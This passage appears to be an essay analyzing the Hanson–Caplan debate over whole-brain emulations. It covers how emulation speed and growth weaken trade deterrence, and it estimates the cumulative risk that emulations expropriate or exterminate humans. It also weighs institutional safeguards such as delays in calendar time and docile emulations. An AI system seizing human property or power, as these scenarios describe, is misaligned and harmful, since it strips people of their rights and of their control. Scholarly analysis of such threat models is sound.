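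Research on friendship gives some idea of how many messages humans would need to send. *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* (Dunbar, 2025) reports that people need contact at least once a week to keep their five or so closest relationships, once a month for the closest 15, and once a year for the wider network of about 150. Texting seems to work as well as meeting in person. Closeness to a friend falls measurably after a few months without enough contact, and a close friend probably becomes an acquaintance after about three years without any.

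If emulations needed contact as often in subjective time as humans do, a human would have to write every ten minutes, day and night, to remain one of an emulation's closest friends. The human would have to write every 44 minutes to stay among the closest 15, and about every nine hours to stay in the wider network, so three messages a day would be enough for that. A human who sent nothing for a weekend would be silent for more than five subjective years.

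A human could send three messages a day to each of a few emulation friends, but not to many. A human with 125 such friends, the number needed in the earlier example, would spend more than 12 hours a day writing to them at two minutes a message.

Family ties may need less attention than friendships. *Managing Relationship Decay* followed 25 students for 18 months after they left school. They grew less close to their friends but closer to their relatives, including distant ones. If emulations are similar, they might stay fond of their human relatives through long silences. But an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human would live through 18 months in about 13 hours, and nobody knows whether family feeling can last for centuries.

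### More time to prepare for a boycott

Speed also makes humans' threats less effective. If humans took a week to respond to a broken promise, emulations would have 19 subjective years to prepare. A boycott that took three months to organize would give them 250 subjective years to work out how to do without whatever humans planned to withhold. Such preparation would lower T in the decision rule for attack, because emulations would lose less when trade stopped.

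But thinking faster does not make everything else faster. Hanson expects physical transport across a city to seem very slow to a typical emulation. An economy that doubles every month grows by only about 17% in a week. In that same week, emulations could spend 19 subjective years designing a replacement for something humans supplied, but they would still have only a week to build it. Humans would therefore do better to threaten to withhold something that takes a long time to make or grow than to threaten to withhold advice or services.

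### Why speed alone need not favor attack

A year's trade provides little per subjective year to an emulation that experiences 1,000 subjective years in that time. In the earlier example, trade worth 5 a year kept the peace because the potential attacker valued all future trade at 100 and an attack at only 70, giving each year 95% of the weight of the year before. The same trade gives the emulation only 0.005 per subjective year. If it discounts each subjective year at the same rate, all future trade is worth 0.1 to it.

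But the value of the prize may shrink just as much. Suppose the prize is land that was worth 100 because it yields 5 a year. To the same emulation, the land is also worth only 0.1, so spending 20 on a fight with a 90% chance of winning it would be foolish. The cost of fighting comes immediately, while the income arrives over thousands of subjective years.

Speed would favor attack if the attacker could quickly use what it seized, such as a stockpile of fuel or chips, or sell it to someone more patient. It would discourage attacks to seize land that the attacker had to keep. Emulations may also be more patient than the example assumes. An investment that doubles every month grows by only 0.8% per subjective year, so any emulation willing to save would have to give considerable weight to the distant future.

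### Growth makes human trade matter less

Economic growth is a bigger problem than speed, because it can make trade with humans less important while making human property more valuable. Humans can't double their output every month. If emulations' income doubled every month while their trade with humans stayed the same size, a share of income that started at 1% would fall to 0.016% after six months and 0.0002% after a year.

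Land rents, meanwhile, might rise with the economy. In the original example, leaving speed aside, if the prize and the cost of fighting both doubled in the first month, an attack would be worth 140. Trade would still be worth 100, so it would no longer deter an attack.

This decline would seem slow to emulations. The relative importance of human trade would halve every 83 subjective years, or little more than once in a typical worker's career. That might reduce the danger Copeland describes, in which leaders go to war because they expect to lose valuable trade soon.

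All of this depends on very fast growth, which Caplan thinks is absurd. He argued on Econlib that zoning, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would prevent the economy from doubling every month, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that people could have said the same before farming or industry. Growth sped up enormously both times, but two cases are weak evidence for monthly doubling.

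### Laws that could change overnight

Emulations could spend a subjective year debating whether humans should keep their property, and finish in less than nine hours. Humans might go to bed with secure rights and wake up without them, even though the legislature had held long hearings and considered every objection. If the law required the legislature to consult humans first, emulations would have to wait subjective decades for a proper answer, and they would probably come to resent the requirement.

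A delay measured in calendar time could help protect humans. If no change to property law could take effect for a calendar month, emulations that voted to seize human property would wait 83 subjective years for the proceeds, and many would have retired by then. The rule would protect humans only if repealing it also took a month. Retired emulations running at human speed would have good reason to defend the rule.

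Humans would need to establish rules like this early. Hanson told MIT IDE that the shift to an emulation economy could happen within five years of starting, and that people should prepare for it rather than wait for clear signs.

### Caplan's argument about accumulated risk

Even a law that rarely failed might not protect humans for long. In his Econlib review of Hanson's book, Caplan calculated that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

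If the risk in each generation is q and does not depend on what happened before, the chance of at least one expropriation in n generations is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the risk per generation, is 0.5%, the cumulative risk reaches 40% after about 100 generations. For emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, fitting 100 generations into one calendar year would require a new generation every ten subjective years, which is very short. With 25-year generations, there are 40 generations in a calendar year and the risk is about 18%. If a generation lasts a century, like a career in Hanson's scenario, there are ten generations and the risk is about 5%.

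Caplan's figure is therefore probably too high given his own assumption about q, but his argument still holds. With 25-year generations, the risk of expropriation over two years is 33%. The risk would stay within 1% a year only if emulations expropriated humans no more than about once in 100,000 subjective years, roughly 20 times as long as people have kept written records.

Slower growth would preserve the value of human trade for longer, but it could make matters worse by exposing humans to many more generations of emulations. Hanson guesses that the era would last only a year or two, partly because the economy doubled about seven to ten times in each past era. If each doubling took a year, ten of them would take a decade. Emulations would go through 400 generations of 25 subjective years in that time, and the accumulated risk would be 87%.

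### Whether the risk would stay constant

Some dangers might not increase with subjective time. If emulations turned on humans mainly because of energy shortages or other physical events, faster thinking would not make those events more frequent. Emulations would also experience economic change as slow, so each generation might face fewer crises than a human generation does. But political ambition and new ideas could develop as fast as emulations think.

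The generations might not be independent either. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the shared institutions are sound and pose no risk, and a 5% chance that they are so weak that each generation has a 10% chance of expropriating humans. The average risk in the first generation is still 0.5%, but the risk over 40 generations is only about 5%, compared with 18% if the generations were independent. Each peaceful generation makes it more likely that the institutions were sound from the start.

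A long peace could also strengthen institutions, as people come to rely on them and lose the habit of questioning them. If the risk started at 0.5% per generation and halved every ten generations, the cumulative risk would never exceed about 7%. If it doubled every ten generations, the cumulative risk would reach about 66% after 40 generations.

Caplan thinks the risk of hostility would probably rise. He wrote on Econlib (2016) that emulations would develop a radically separate identity and social network within a few of their own generations, which could lead to genocidal conflict. The medieval ports that Jha studied are evidence against this, because they stayed peaceful for more than two centuries after the original trade had declined. But a typical emulation would live through two centuries in about ten weeks of human time.

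Data on how long states last give limited support to Caplan. Resilience reports that an earlier study of 42 empires found that an empire's chance of ending did not change with its age. *The vulnerability of aging states*, by a team led by Marten Scheffer, used a larger sample and found that the risk rose over a state's first 200 years and then leveled off. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* gives the sample as 324 premodern states over five millennia. It also quotes the archaeologist Tim Kohler's view that droughts and other outside shocks are often just triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. If Kohler is right, the decay of emulation institutions might follow subjective time. But these data are only a rough guide to the risk that minorities will be robbed, which can happen in a stable state and need not happen when a state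 falls.

### Hanson's answer, and docile emulations

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias without disputing Caplan's arithmetic. He said he had offered only a reasonable hope, with few guarantees. Caplan responded in a second Econlib post, asking, "Is my argument wrong? If so, why?"

Hanson and Caplan may not have disagreed much about the size of the danger. In their debate, Hanson put the chance of extermination within a year at 30% at most. Spread over 40 generations, that comes to about 0.9% per generation, which is higher than the figure Caplan had used. But Hanson's best guess may have been much lower than this upper limit.

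Caplan himself did not expect emulations to rebel. In his calculation, he accepted Hanson's view that they would be psychologically much like humans, but he thought their makers would copy docile people, and that the emulations would leave humans in charge of business and politics.

Hanson replied that people have varied greatly in how hard they work and how readily they submit to a boss, while remaining recognizably human. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average between about 1820 and 1850. Hanson therefore expected emulations to be somewhat more submissive than today's workers, but thought extreme submission implausible.

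Docility would help as long as humans gave the orders. But in Hanson's account, the top managers are emulations that run even faster than their workers and may own much of the firm. If a manager decided to take human property, a docile workforce would be less likely to refuse.
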